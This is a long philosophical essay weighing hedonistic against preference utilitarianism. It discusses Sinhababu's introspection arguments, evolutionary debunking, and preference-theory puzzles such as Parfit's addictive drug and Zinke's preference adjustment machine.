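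This reasoning needs some care because Sinhababu rejects a similar argument from some opponents, who defend moral intuition by pointing out that intuition works well in mathematics and logic. He answers that a good record elsewhere doesn't justify trusting a process that has a bad record in ethics, just as the general reliability of testimony is no reason to trust a compulsive gambler about the next spin of the roulette wheel. He can say that introspection has no bad record in ethics, but it has hardly any record there, since the only moral beliefs he attributes to it are that pleasure is good and that displeasure is bad.

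We can only introspect our own experience, and only at the time we have it. Sinhababu uses the lemon example again to argue from our own pleasure to everyone's. If my experience of yellow is bright, then any experience exactly like it is also bright, whether someone else has it or I have it next year. So if my pleasure is good because of what it is like, exactly similar pleasures are good whoever has them and whenever they occur. We can defend Mill's step from one person's happiness to another's in the same way, since someone who accepts that their own pleasure is good in this sense can't consistently deny that other people's is.

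### Evolution and selective doubt

Sinhababu thinks evolution could replace disagreement as the reason for doubting our other moral beliefs. Street (2006) gives the best-known argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever attitudes anyone has. She observes that people in many cultures agree that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay those who help them. Natural selection explains this well, because creatures with the opposite tendencies would have neglected or attacked their young and left few descendants.

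Street asks realists how evolution's influence on our values is related to the truth about value. If there is no relation, evolution has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and most of our values are probably wrong. If realists answer that our ancestors survived because they could grasp truths about value, they are proposing a scientific hypothesis, which Street argues is a bad one. She concludes that we should give up realism and accept that value depends on our attitudes.

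In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that one moral principle, impartial benevolence, survives. Natural selection would hardly favour people who gave a stranger's good the same weight as their own, so they attribute our belief in this principle to reason, a general capacity that has obvious survival value and also lets us grasp other necessary truths. But we would expect natural selection to make us favour ourselves and our relatives, so they think we should discount that tendency. If this argument worked, it would settle Sidgwick's conflict between self-interest and benevolence in favour of benevolence.

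Crisp (2025), in a paper with the same title as theirs, doubts that the two principles differ in this way. Life in groups would favour people who cared about their relatives and somewhat more about themselves, but not people who cared only about themselves. Strict egoism is therefore no more likely than strict impartiality to be a product of evolution. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that evolution can explain benevolence too.

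*Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane 2014) raises a more damaging objection. Benevolence gives no guidance without beliefs about what is good or bad for people, such as the belief that pain is bad, and no evaluative belief is easier to explain by natural selection than that one. Street herself asks how many descendants we should expect of a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. So if an evolutionary origin discredits our partiality to our children, it also discredits our belief that pain is bad, and benevolence no longer gives us any guidance. If careful reflection supports the belief about pain regardless of its origin, a parent can say that it also supports her belief that she owes more to her own child, and then the argument against partiality fails.

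Preference utilitarianism faces a similar problem. Kahane thinks evolution can explain the belief that it is good to get what we want almost as easily as it can explain the belief about pain. The accounts of welfare most likely to survive would be odd ones, such as the view that the good life consists of ascetic contemplation. He had already argued in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) that if such arguments work at all, they will force us to revise our values radically.

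Sinhababu argues that natural selection made introspection reliable, because animals that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have made poor use of their senses. If we believe that pleasure is good because of introspection, the belief is a by-product of a reliable capacity. Our partiality to our children can't be defended this way. This would give hedonists the asymmetry that Kahane says de Lazari-Radek and Singer lack.

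Kahane considers an appeal to introspection and finds it obscure. He distinguishes knowing what pain is like from knowing that it is bad. An animal benefits from noticing that it is in pain and trying to make the pain stop. It is hard to see what more it would gain from correctly believing that pain is bad independently of its attitudes. Selection would also have given us a strong disposition to believe that pain is bad whenever we feel it. Kahane asks how we can be confident that the belief comes from introspection and not from this disposition. We can't settle this by introspection, since Sinhababu himself notes that psychologists regard it as an unreliable guide to the causes of our mental states. In *Strangers to ourselves*, Delon draws on Nietzsche to argue that appealing to introspection does not answer evolutionary doubts.

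### Feeling good and being good

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a similar distinction to argue against everyone who tries to establish hedonism by introspection. He is willing to grant that all pleasures share a feeling and that we are directly aware of it. But he points out that "pleasure feels good" describes an experience, while "pleasure is good" means, in this debate, that there is reason to produce pleasure for its own sake. So someone who believes that nothing is good or bad can still agree that a hot bath feels wonderful.

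How serious this is depends on what goodness is. Non-naturalists believe it is something beyond everything we could describe without words like "good" and "ought". They already have trouble explaining how we could know about it. Carlsmith asks us to suppose that this property belonged to eating bricks, or to nothing at all. We would still have all our current beliefs about value, because on the usual non-naturalist view goodness has no effects in the world. Being directly aware of pleasure doesn't help, because pleasure is one of the things we can describe without words like "good" and "ought".

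The hedonist could reply that introspection makes us aware of the goodness of pleasure as well as the feeling. But then the lemon is no longer a good comparison, because the brightness of yellow is part of what it is like to see yellow, whereas non-naturalists deny that goodness is part of what pleasure is like. Other people could also claim a special awareness of value. Carlsmith imagines that Phoebe, a physicist, has firmly refused to enter an experience machine, but a neighbour drugs her and puts her in one because she will enjoy it more than her real life. A witness feels certain that this is wrong. If the hedonist can perceive a value beyond the natural world, it is hard to see why the witness can't.

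Naturalists such as Sinhababu believe that goodness is identical to some natural property, so they have less trouble explaining how we could know about it. They still need to establish which property it is, and Carlsmith argues that introspection can't establish that. A person can look at a glass of water indefinitely without seeing that it is H₂O. Sinhababu makes much the same point when he says that even if X and Y are identical, someone may know that X is present without being in a position to know that Y is. A naturalist therefore needs a separate argument that goodness is pleasure, and step 6 is only as strong as that argument.

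### Two ways to connect them

In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Sharon Hewitt Rawlette tries to connect pleasure and goodness by definition. She holds that we get the concept of intrinsic goodness, the goodness a thing has apart from its effects, from feeling pleasure. Someone who had never felt pleasure or pain might still pursue some things and avoid others, but would not know what it means for something to be good in itself. She imagines a scientist who lists all the qualities of human experience, such as colours, sounds and smells, and finds two that can only be described as "good" and "bad". She concludes that these qualities belong both to how the world is and to how it ought to be.

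Moore's classic objection is that if "good" meant "pleasant", then "Is pleasure good?" would be as pointless a question as "Is pleasure pleasant?", and it doesn't seem to be. Rawlette replies that the question seems open because "good" has several meanings. A torturer's pleasure is bad on the whole, since a person who enjoys torture will do terrible things, but she accepts that the pleasure in itself is as good as any other that feels the same. She thinks that if someone insisted pleasant feelings were intrinsically bad in every way, we would suspect they meant something different by "pleasant".

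People can deny that pleasure is intrinsically good without calling it intrinsically bad, and Carlsmith's nihilist does so without any apparent confusion about the word "pleasant". Kahane also finds it perfectly intelligible to deny that pain is bad. In her dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008, written as Sharon Hewitt), Rawlette anticipates the complaint that she has confused feeling good with moral goodness, and answers that she identifies them deliberately. Carlsmith responds that her conclusion then depends entirely on the definition, and we aren't directly aware that the definition is correct. Preference utilitarians could even accept her use of "good". They would still think there was reason to tell Ada the truth, so the dispute would continue in terms of reasons.

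Rawlette also uses evidence about pain against people like Street, who say that pain is bad only because we are disposed to avoid it. Patients on morphine sometimes report that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it. Rawlette infers that ordinary pain combines a bodily sensation with a separate feeling of badness. She argues that this second component can't be avoidance behaviour, since people sometimes pull away by reflex without feeling pain. She adds that it can't be a plan to avoid the sensation either, since newborn babies feel pain and can't make plans.

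Her other example is Paul Brand, a doctor who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who had lost the sense of pain. The sensors warned patients when they were damaging their hands and feet, but the patients carried on. Brand's team then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients switched it off. Rawlette concludes that the brain needs a danger signal that is both felt and motivating, and that the unpleasantness of pain is such a signal.

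All this makes it plausible that unpleasantness is more than behaviour or planning. But it could still be a simple, unreflective wish for a sensation to stop, which a baby could have and morphine could remove. It may instead be a distinct feeling, and the leprosy patients show that it moves people to act. But a feeling can do that even if people have no reason to act that is independent of what they want.

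Sinhababu's second attempt, in *Naturalistic Arguments*, is what he calls the Universality Argument:

1. Something is good exactly when it should please every possible being that has moral feelings.
2. Something should please a being exactly when it makes that being's pleasure accurate.
3. The only thing that makes pleasure accurate for all these beings is pleasure.
4. So pleasure is goodness.

Sinhababu thinks that pleasure can be accurate. In his view, feelings such as hope and horror represent the world, as sight does, and should match what they represent. He proposes that a feeling matches its object by being like it, as a portrait looks like its sitter and "vroom vroom" sounds like a car. His reason is that if a feeling instead represented whatever normally caused it, hope would represent different things in different cultures and species. If feelings match by likeness, hope is accurate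 about future pleasure because it is pleasant, and horror is accurate about suffering because it is unpleasant.

Sinhababu's argument offers the link that Carlsmith finds missing. But many accurate representations are nothing like their objects. The number on a thermometer can accurately represent the temperature without resembling heat. Sinhababu's main reason for treating accuracy as likeness is that it gives the same moral truth for every possible being, and Street would deny that there is any such truth. A preference theorist also need not accept his first premise, since it defines goodness by how we should feel and not by what we should want or do. He defends the premise by arguing that moral beliefs often fail to move people, as when someone believes that eating meat is wrong and eats it anyway, whereas feelings regularly produce moral beliefs. That may be true, but it concerns how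 people come to have moral beliefs and doesn't settle what those beliefs are about.

Sinhababu uses each of his arguments to defend the other. If someone objects that introspection can't detect moral value, he replies that value is pleasure, which introspection plainly can detect. If someone objects that pleasure is not the only good, he replies that belief in other goods comes from unreliable sources. This gives introspection a much smaller role than it first seemed to have. We can use it to tell when we are feeling pleasure, which few people doubted, but the claim that pleasure is goodness has to come from the theory of accurate feelings.

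### Whether disagreement counts against hedonism too

Most people reject hedonism, so the argument from disagreement might defeat its own conclusion. Sinhababu agrees that hedonism is counterintuitive and expects it to keep feeling wrong even to hedonists, just as an optical illusion looks the same after we know the truth. In his view, the opposition comes from moral intuition, the process he has already discredited. He gives a similar explanation for the belief that some pleasures are bad. People who feel guilty about sex may come to believe that sexual pleasure is bad, but that belief comes from the guilt, not from introspecting the pleasure.

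This explanation doesn't cover everyone. Sidgwick was a hedonist, but he couldn't find a feeling common to all pleasures. Feldman, also a hedonist, thinks that pleasures have "just about nothing in common phenomenologically", that is, in how they feel. Carlsmith grants that there is a common feeling, but doesn't think that being aware of it makes him aware of any reason to promote it. None of them seems misled by guilt or disgust. They disagree with Sinhababu about what we can learn from introspection, the source he relies on.

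He replies to Feldman that if pleasures feel good in fundamentally different ways, introspection reveals several kinds of goodness, one for each kind of pleasure. This keeps introspection reliable, but a hedonistic utilitarian needs to add pleasures together, and it isn't clear how to add different kinds of goodness.

Philosophers also disagree about the premises of Sinhababu's argument, including whether moral truths are objective and whether goodness could be a natural property. He answers that there is less disagreement about how to form beliefs than about morality, so his argument doesn't undermine itself. This reply is reasonable for a principle like "don't trust wishful thinking", but much less convincing for the claim that hope represents pleasure by resembling it. Crisp now thinks that when philosophers who are about equally capable disagree, each should suspend judgement about their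 own view, even though it will still seem true to them. If he is right, Sinhababu has done more to weaken the intuitions against hedonism than to show that hedonism is true.

### From good feelings to the greatest total

Even if introspection showed that every pleasure is good, whoever has it, the doctor in the epidemic could agree that her patients' happiness is as good as hers and still ask why she should give up her own for it. She can likewise recognize that someone else's experience of yellow is bright without having any reason to act on it.

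Rawlette gives three arguments that other people's pleasure and pain give us reasons to act. First, it seems to us that anyone who can relieve our pain ought to do so. Second, the feeling of pain contains no reference to who should act. Third, personal identity is probably just continuity among experiences, desires and beliefs, which seems the wrong sort of thing to determine whose future pain matters. The first argument won't persuade an egoist whose pain doesn't seem that way. The second doesn't show that everyone should act, because a feeling that doesn't refer to anyone doesn't refer to everyone either. The third is more substantial, but it doesn't depend on introspection. Crisp notes that egoists could accept this view of identity and still try to make their own series of experiences go as well as possible. Carlsmith adds that doubts about the self might lead to an even narrower egoism,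 in which a person at each moment has reason to care only about the pleasure of that moment.

The goodness of each pleasure also doesn't show that we should add pleasures up. If two people each see a bright yellow, nobody sees a yellow that is twice as bright, and nobody feels the sum of two people's pleasures. Sinhababu thinks that, by the meaning of "good", a state of affairs with more goodness is better, other things being equal. Someone who rejects sum-ranking can agree that giving one person more pleasure, without taking any from anyone else, makes things better. This doesn't settle whether 10 units each for two people is better than 25 for one and none for the other, which Mill's argument also left open. Plain addition favours the unequal outcome. If we instead take the square root of each person's pleasure before adding, the equal outcome scores √10 + √10, or about 6.3, and the unequal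 one √25 + √0, or 5. Under both rules, an outcome is better if someone has more pleasure and nobody has less.

Rawlette argues in the dissertation that aiming at anything except the greatest total would arbitrarily ignore the value of some experiences. The square-root rule ignores nobody's pleasure, although it gives an extra unit less weight when it goes to someone who already has a lot. If she objected that this discounts part of that unit's value, she would be assuming that a unit of pleasure always adds the same amount to the value of the outcome, which is what she needs to show.

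Sinhababu suggests that we can derive a utilitarian structure from the intensity of feelings, because the better an outcome is, the more intensely everyone should hope for it. But by his own standard, a feeling is accurate when it resembles its object. A mild hope resembles a mild pleasure, and it equally resembles each of a thousand mild pleasures in different people. Resemblance therefore doesn't imply that we should hope for all thousand pleasures a thousand times as strongly as for one.

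He acknowledges that getting from hedonism to utilitarianism requires further principles about adding and about consequences. The conceptual truths he relies on establish only that an act is better, other things being equal, if it helps bring about a better state of affairs, and he grants that a duty could coherently outweigh this. He answers that we have no reliable evidence of such duties. If pleasure is the only thing we know to count in favour of an act, we have some reason to prefer the act that produces more of it, but it doesn't follow that we must always produce as much as we can. The doctor might do better by treating one more patient after forty hours without sleep, but the argument doesn't show that it would be wrong for her to go to bed.

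## Why preferences might be what counts, and which ones

Introspection can at most show us that something in our own experience is good. Preference utilitarians think people care about much more than their own experience. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, points out that we want to have success and other people's love, not just to believe we have them. Parents who make sacrifices for their children may be happy to do so, but their main aim is the children's happiness. Sometimes pleasure even depends on an earlier desire, as when fans enjoy a victory because they wanted their team to win.

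This is good evidence that people pursue more than pleasure. But Sidgwick accepted that and remained a hedonist. Preference theorists need a further premise to infer what is good for people from what they want.

### The case for preferences

Defenders of preference satisfaction most often argue from the premise that what is good for someone must connect with what they care about. Philosophers call this internalism about well-being, or the resonance constraint. Peter Railton (1986) held that nothing is good in itself for a person unless they would find it "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if they were rational and aware. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, agrees that it is hard to believe we could benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her.

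Heathwood suspects that most people who accept this principle do so because it simply seems right. That makes it an intuition, though a more general one than a verdict about Ada. The principle is a problem for hedonists who think pleasure is a distinctive feeling, because someone might have the feeling and not care about it, but not for hedonists who define pleasure as an experience the person wants. Because the principle sets only a necessary condition, someone who thinks we benefit only from things that are both wanted and worth having can accept it too.

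A different argument appeals to each person's authority over their own life. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi calls this "preference autonomy", the principle that in deciding what is good for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He accepts that people sometimes want what is bad for them, but he thinks this makes sense only if it means that their deeper preferences conflict with what they are now trying to get.

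Hedonists can also make sense of it by saying that what he wants will make him miserable. Harsanyi grants that they can easily tell rational wants from irrational ones. His remaining argument is that it would be arrogant to overrule a careful adult about her own good. Many people agree, but they may be confusing the question of who should decide with the question of who is right. Ada's friend could believe that Ada is entitled to decide what she learns and also that learning it will leave her worse off. Utilitarians can't treat that entitlement as basic, so they have a motive to count Ada's wishes as part of her welfare, but having that motive isn't evidence that her wishes are part of it.

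Some people like the preference view because it seems to need no values beyond the wants that already exist. Tomasik offers an intuition for it by imagining a universe without life, in which nothing matters. He then adds Chris, who cares only about building domino towers, so building them matters. Next he adds Dorothy, who cares only about preventing towers, and cares twice as much as Chris does. He concludes that it is now best to have no towers, and that the same reasoning applied to any number of individuals gives preference utilitarianism. A hedonist can agree that nothing matters in the lifeless universe, since it contains no pleasure either, but say that what matters after that is how Chris and Dorothy feel. Tomasik's conclusion also assumes that a want twice as strong deserves twice the weight.

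A more formal version of the point about economy comes from philosophers Heathwood mentions, who identify being good for someone with being wanted by that person. This adds nothing to the world that science could not describe, but neither does Sinhababu's identification of goodness with pleasure. Heathwood also describes an argument from the theory that people have reason only to satisfy their own desires. People surely always have some reason to do what is in their own interest, and it would be easy to see why if their interest consisted in getting what they want. But utilitarians can hardly use this argument. If the doctor in the epidemic has reason only to satisfy her own desires, and staying would serve none of them, she has no reason to stay for her patients' sake.

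Heathwood's remaining, more modest strategy is to start with the plausible idea that getting what we want is one thing that is good for us, suppose that it is the only one, and look for counterexamples. This is reflective equilibrium applied to a single hypothesis, so the case for the preference view depends heavily on how well it can account for wants that seem to be counterexamples.

### Getting what we want, and the things we want

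Tomasik also appeals to the Golden Rule. He ultimately wants his own preferences to be satisfied, so he thinks the nicest way to treat others is to satisfy theirs. But someone who wants the rainforest to survive usually just wants it to survive, and may not care whether one more of her preferences is satisfied.

Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, distinguish two versions of preference utilitarianism. On the satisfaction interpretation, which Österberg defends, people getting what they want is good in itself. On the object interpretation, which Rabinowicz defends, the thing they want is good in itself, in this case the survival of the forest. The forest's survival achieves both goods, but only because people want it to survive.

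*Värde grundat på preferens* (Rabinowicz 1996), a shorter essay in Swedish, connects these versions with two pictures of the ideal utilitarian. One is a benevolent spectator who stands back from everyone's concerns. The other is a participant who identifies with other people and adopts their preferences, so that the forest comes to matter to her for its own sake.

Rabinowicz's main argument is that values should match what moves us. Someone curious about relativity theory wants to understand it, and the object interpretation counts that understanding as good. He adds a point from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century critic of hedonism. If we cared only about having our preferences satisfied, we would have no preferences to satisfy. The satisfaction interpretation therefore works only if people care about things to which it gives no value. Rabinowicz finds it hard to understand why getting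 what we want should be worth anything if everything we want is worthless.

Österberg's side can answer that a thing worthless in itself can still be good for a person who wants it. Whether a ball crosses a line has no importance in itself, for example, but it can matter a great deal to the players. This answer keeps the focus on people's welfare, which Rabinowicz gives up. Rabinowicz accepts that beautiful landscapes in deserted places could be good without being good for anyone. He also thinks that if people actually want the forest to survive even in circumstances where nobody would care about it, its survival would be good in those circumstances. He compares this to the way we use "one metre". A convention fixes the length, but his umbrella would still be a metre long if people had adopted a different convention.

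Utilitarianism has a different purpose on this view. A satisfaction theorist tries to benefit people and looks at what they want to find out how. An object theorist such as Rabinowicz tries to bring about what people care about, even if nobody is better off, and so is no longer adding up anyone's welfare. van Roojen (1996) suggests that object theorists defer to people as the best judges of what is valuable, which is a different way of taking preferences seriously. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) conclude that the object interpretation isn't utilitarianism at all, since it implies that a world without preferences could have value.

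One can avoid this by applying the object interpretation to welfare alone. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, argues that what is good for someone who wants to dance is the dancing, not the combination of dancing and wanting to dance. He grants that the two interpretations may agree completely about how well off each person is. If they do, they give the same totals, and a utilitarian can choose whichever better explains why dancing is good for the dancer.

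### Mistaken wants

Suppose Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than A. Harsanyi would count Ron's informed preference for A. More generally, he distinguishes people's manifest preferences, which their behaviour reveals, from their true preferences. True preferences are his version of the idealised preferences that Brandt and others proposed, with the added condition that the person is in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

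Ron's case has a simpler answer. He wants B only in order to get well, and most preference theorists count only what people want for its own sake. Heathwood gives a harder example, in which he longs for a slice of cherry pie for its own sake, not knowing that he has become allergic to cherries. Idealisers reply that he wouldn't want the pie if he knew. Heathwood prefers to say that eating it would be good for him in itself but would frustrate many of his later wants, such as not feeling sick and going for a hike. If the pie satisfies a want of strength 4 and the illness frustrates wants with a total strength of 20, he is worse off by 16, counting only his actual wants.

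Idealising preferences also causes problems. James Griffin, who did not like caviar, pointed out that he might want it if he fully appreciated what it was like, but that giving him some now would not benefit him. Railton's solution is to ask what the informed Griffin would want for the actual, uninformed one. But the informed Griffin might despise his ignorant self and wish him ill. We could require the informed Griffin to be benevolent, but on this theory what is good for Griffin is whatever someone who wanted what was good for him would want him to have. Heathwood thinks this looks viciously circular.

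### The stranger on the train

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. If every satisfied want benefits the person who has it, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

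Parfit considers a theory that counts only our preferences about our own lives, which he calls the Success Theory. In Ada's case, it would drop Ben's mild wish about what she learns, raising the total for telling her from +4 to +6. Mark Overvold proposed a stricter rule, which counts a want only if the thing wanted can happen only while the person exists. The stranger can recover whether or not Parfit exists, so under this rule the recovery does Parfit no good. Heathwood objects that these rules exclude sports fans' desire for their team to win. Some fans want this as much as they want anything for themselves, and it seems odd to deny that the victory is good for them just because it isn't about them.

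He himself suggests that a satisfied want benefits us only if we are aware of it. The fans benefit when they hear the result, and Parfit would benefit if he learned that the stranger had recovered. The drawback is that Ada's partner did her no harm by deceiving her, as long as she never found out and the deception affected nothing else in her experience. Heathwood notes that some philosophers would rather accept that Parfit's life goes better even if he never learns of the recovery.

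The problem arises only if satisfying a want is supposed to benefit the person who has it. It doesn't arise on Rabinowicz's object interpretation, where the stranger's recovery can count as good because people want it, whether or not it improves Parfit's life.

### Past wants and the wants of the dead

Suppose a man wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but comes to dread it as the day approaches. It would be strange to make him jump because his past desire to do so, added up over the years, outweighs his present desire not to. R. M. Hare therefore counted only people's preferences about what happens at the time they have them. Harsanyi likewise uses only a person's present preferences, though these may be about the future.

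Hare's rule also excludes the wish of Broome's parent that her children should prosper after her death. Many people think such wishes still count, and they follow the wishes of the dead about burial even when nobody alive would mind if they didn't. One reply is that some wants are conditional on our still having them. The skydiver wanted to jump only if he still felt like it on the day, whereas people who choose a burial place don't expect to want anything by then. Dale Dorsey replies instead that satisfying a past want benefits the person at the time they had it. On his view, the parent's life went better while she was alive because her children prospered later.

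Both replies leave utilitarians with a problem, because far more people have died than are now alive. If past generations wanted their descendants to keep their religion, and those preferences still count fully, they could outweigh the preferences of everyone now living.

Heathwood considers a case that also counts against Hare. If the man would strongly regret for years that he hadn't jumped, it may be in his interest to jump despite his fear. This suggests counting wants about the present and the past but ignoring wants about the future. The requirement of awareness that dealt with Parfit's stranger would also explain this asymmetry, which otherwise looks arbitrary. People can be aware of having got what they wanted in the past, but they can't yet be aware of getting what they want for the future.

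### Wants shaped by deprivation

People who can't get what they want often stop wanting it. Jon Elster, writing in Sen and Williams's collection, compared them to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society when the society may have shaped those wants by limiting what people could have.

Suppose a girl wants an education with strength 8 and a peaceful home with strength 3. Her family keeps her out of school, but her home is peaceful. If we subtract the strength of her frustrated wants from that of her satisfied ones, she scores 3 − 8 = −5. After some years she no longer wants an education, and her score rises to 3. The preference view can still criticise the family, because she would have scored 11 if they had sent her to school and kept the home peaceful. So the view doesn't have to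 treat giving up a want as equal to satisfying it.

It does worse when we ask what to do for her now. She doesn't currently want a place at school, so it implies that we should offer the place to someone who still hopes for one, unless going to school would change what she wants later. An idealiser will reply that she would want the place if she knew what education was like. Perhaps she would, but even fully informed people may not want something they gave up hoping for long ago.

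We also can't dismiss every want that people have adapted to their circumstances. A climber who loses the use of her legs and comes to love painting has adapted too, and few people would discount that love. Elster distinguished deliberate changes like hers from the fox's unconscious one, and Donald Bruckner proposed asking whether the person endorses the new preference on reflection. This test distinguishes the climber from many people in the girl's position. But if the girl reflects and endorses staying at home, anyone who still objects must be relying on something other than her preferences, such as the injustice of how she came to have them.

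### Malice, and wants about other people's lives

Harsanyi would exclude preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice from the utilitarian sum, even if people would still have them when fully informed. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite.

However, goodwill towards a bully means wanting things to go well for him, and on the preference view they go well for him when he gets what he wants. Adding up gains and losses will often still protect his victim. If the bully gains 3 from humiliating a victim who loses 20, the total is −17. But if ten bullies each gain 3, the total is +10. Harsanyi wants to exclude the bullies' gains whatever the numbers are, and his appeal to goodwill doesn't explain why they shouldn't count. He admits that a satisfactory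 theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward, and leaves it for another occasion.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, finds it unclear whether Harsanyi excludes the satisfaction of malicious desires from a person's own welfare or only from the social total. If Harsanyi thinks that satisfying these desires doesn't benefit the person who has them, he must explain how they differ from other desires that people would still have if fully informed. If he thinks it does benefit that person but the total should leave the benefit out, then the total no longer measures everyone's welfare, and he has given up welfarism.

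Ronald Dworkin's objection, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), applies to kind preferences as well as cruel ones. He distinguishes personal preferences, about what we get ourselves, from external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty swimmers want the pool and fifty theatregoers want the theatre, all with strength 3, so the theatre leads 150 to 120. Another twenty people never swim, but they admire athletes and want the pool with strength 2. If we count their preferences, the pool wins 160 to 150. Dworkin calls this double counting, because the swimmers benefit from other people's preferences on their behalf as well as their own. Where the external preferences are racist, people may get less simply because others despise them.

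Nothing in the pool example is counted twice, because the twenty admirers are different people from the swimmers and each has one preference. It is reasonable to object that the swimmers get more because they are popular, but this objection is about fairness between people, not about what is good for each of them.

Excluding every preference about other people would also exclude a parent's desperate wish for a sick child to recover. But counting them all has an odd consequence for generous people. In one of Heathwood's examples, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you pretend to be full because you think taking it would be selfish. You never regret it. On the whole, you most wanted your friend to have the slice, so the simple preference view implies that you did what was best for yourself, even though you seem to have made a small sacrifice.

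Heathwood solves this by distinguishing two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, we want whatever we are disposed to try to bring about, so anything we do voluntarily is something we wanted to do. In the other sense, we want only what genuinely attracts us. In the behavioural sense, you wanted your friend to have the slice, but you were attracted to eating it yourself. Heathwood counts only genuine attraction, so he can say that you lost out. He can also allow that parents benefit when their child recovers, because few things attract them more.

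### Addiction and life as a whole

Parfit's best-known objection to adding up wants is a thought experiment in which he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you would wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire would be neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. Parfit would give you plenty of the drug, so you would never have to wait, and the drug would have no pleasant or painful effects. If each morning's desire has strength 5, satisfying it every day for a year would add 1,825 to your total. Parfit expects that few of us would accept the offer.

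He concludes that we should count only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a substantial part of it. You would prefer a life without the addiction, even though fewer of your wants would be satisfied. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* equates this theory with the view that welfare is being satisfied with one's life. An obvious difficulty is that animals, small children and some adults have no preferences about their lives as a whole, yet their lives can go well or badly.

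Heathwood points to another difficulty. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you turn it onto a track where it will kill you instead. You prefer this outcome overall, so a theory that goes by your overall preferences seems to imply that dying was best for you. If we instead add up all the wants you would have satisfied by living, we get the right answer, that living would have been better for you, but this also implies that Parfit's drug would benefit you.

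Tomasik expects that most addicts would prefer not to have their cravings, and he would weigh that preference against the craving. This may work for many real addicts. But if we counted only the wants that people want to have, as some philosophers suggest, we would exclude everyone who never thinks about their own wants.

Heathwood again appeals to genuine attraction. Parfit's addict may inject the drug without enthusiasm, like the man in Warren Quinn's example who is simply disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. Heathwood thinks neither gains anything. If the drug does appeal to the addict and has no bad effects, Heathwood accepts that it is a benefit, much like a new hobby. He also accepts that a being without enthusiasm would gain nothing from achieving its goals, and compares such a being to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer.

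This is probably the best reply to Parfit, but it brings the preference view close to hedonism. If we also require people to be aware that their wants are satisfied, as Heathwood suggested for Parfit's stranger, then on Heathwood's account of being pleased, we take pleasure in every satisfied want that benefits us. The theory then differs little from Feldman's hedonism.

### Changing the want instead of the world

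Parfit's offer creates a want and then satisfies it. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, considers the more general possibility of satisfying people by changing what they want. If a want and the world don't match, we can change either one. If someone has a banana but would prefer an apple, we can give her an apple or get her to prefer bananas.

Sometimes it seems right to change a preference rather than satisfy it. Zinke imagines a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. No lessons will help, so her parents might encourage an interest in painting or sport. In another of Zinke's cases, a couple can afford only one honeymoon and want to take it together, but one wants to go to the sea and the other to the mountains. Both can be satisfied only if one of them comes to want something different.

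Then Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine. It deletes all of a person's unsatisfied wants and gives her the strongest possible desire for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she is delighted that it is, or at least wants it to be. Putting everyone in the machine would maximize preference satisfaction for the people who exist, even if nothing else about the world improved. Preference utilitarianism seems to imply that we should do this. Zinke thinks many people will find that unacceptable.

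One might object that most of us strongly want others not to tamper with our wants. Zinke replies that the machine can change that want first, or all our wants at once. Someone who counts past wants can say that the machine still frustrates the wants we had before entering it. But those wants are limited in number and strength, and the machine can create enough new satisfaction to outweigh their frustration.

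Zinke considers the rule that we should satisfy people's existing wants if we can and change them only if we can't. The rule gives the answers most people would like in the cases of the singer, the honeymoon and the machine. But if satisfaction is all that matters, there seems to be no reason to prefer one way of producing it to another. Zinke suspects that any reason will appeal to autonomy, or to people's role in forming their own preferences.

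On Rabinowicz's version, if people now want the forest to survive whether or not they go on caring about it, then making them indifferent and cutting it down destroys something good. But he also accepts that what is valuable depends on which preferences we treat as actual. Once the machine has made everyone indifferent, their new preferences will be the actual ones, and judged by those preferences, nothing will have been lost.

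### Which restrictions belong to the view

We can correct Ron's mistake about the medicine by appealing only to his own wish to get well. Asking what he would want after a complete education is harder to justify, because we might then give him things he cares about as little as Griffin cared about the caviar. The idea that a person's good must connect with what they care about supports idealising their preferences only a little.

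Heathwood points out that the same idea supports counting only genuine attraction, since Railton wrote of what we find "compelling or attractive". But it doesn't support requiring awareness, because Ada cares intensely about whether her partner is faithful even though she doesn't know he is deceiving her. To deny that his deception harmed her, we have to assume that someone's life can't get worse unless their experience changes, which is a reason to be a hedonist.

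Respect for people's own judgement is instead a reason to favour what they choose after reflection, including their preferences about their lives as a whole, over what attracts them at the time. Heathwood describes a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes. He gets what he has decided he wants, but hardly anything he is attracted to. The month went well by his own judgement but was miserable if we count his attractions. So the two most popular reasons for the preference view support counting different preferences, and preference theorists can't use both to defend a single version.

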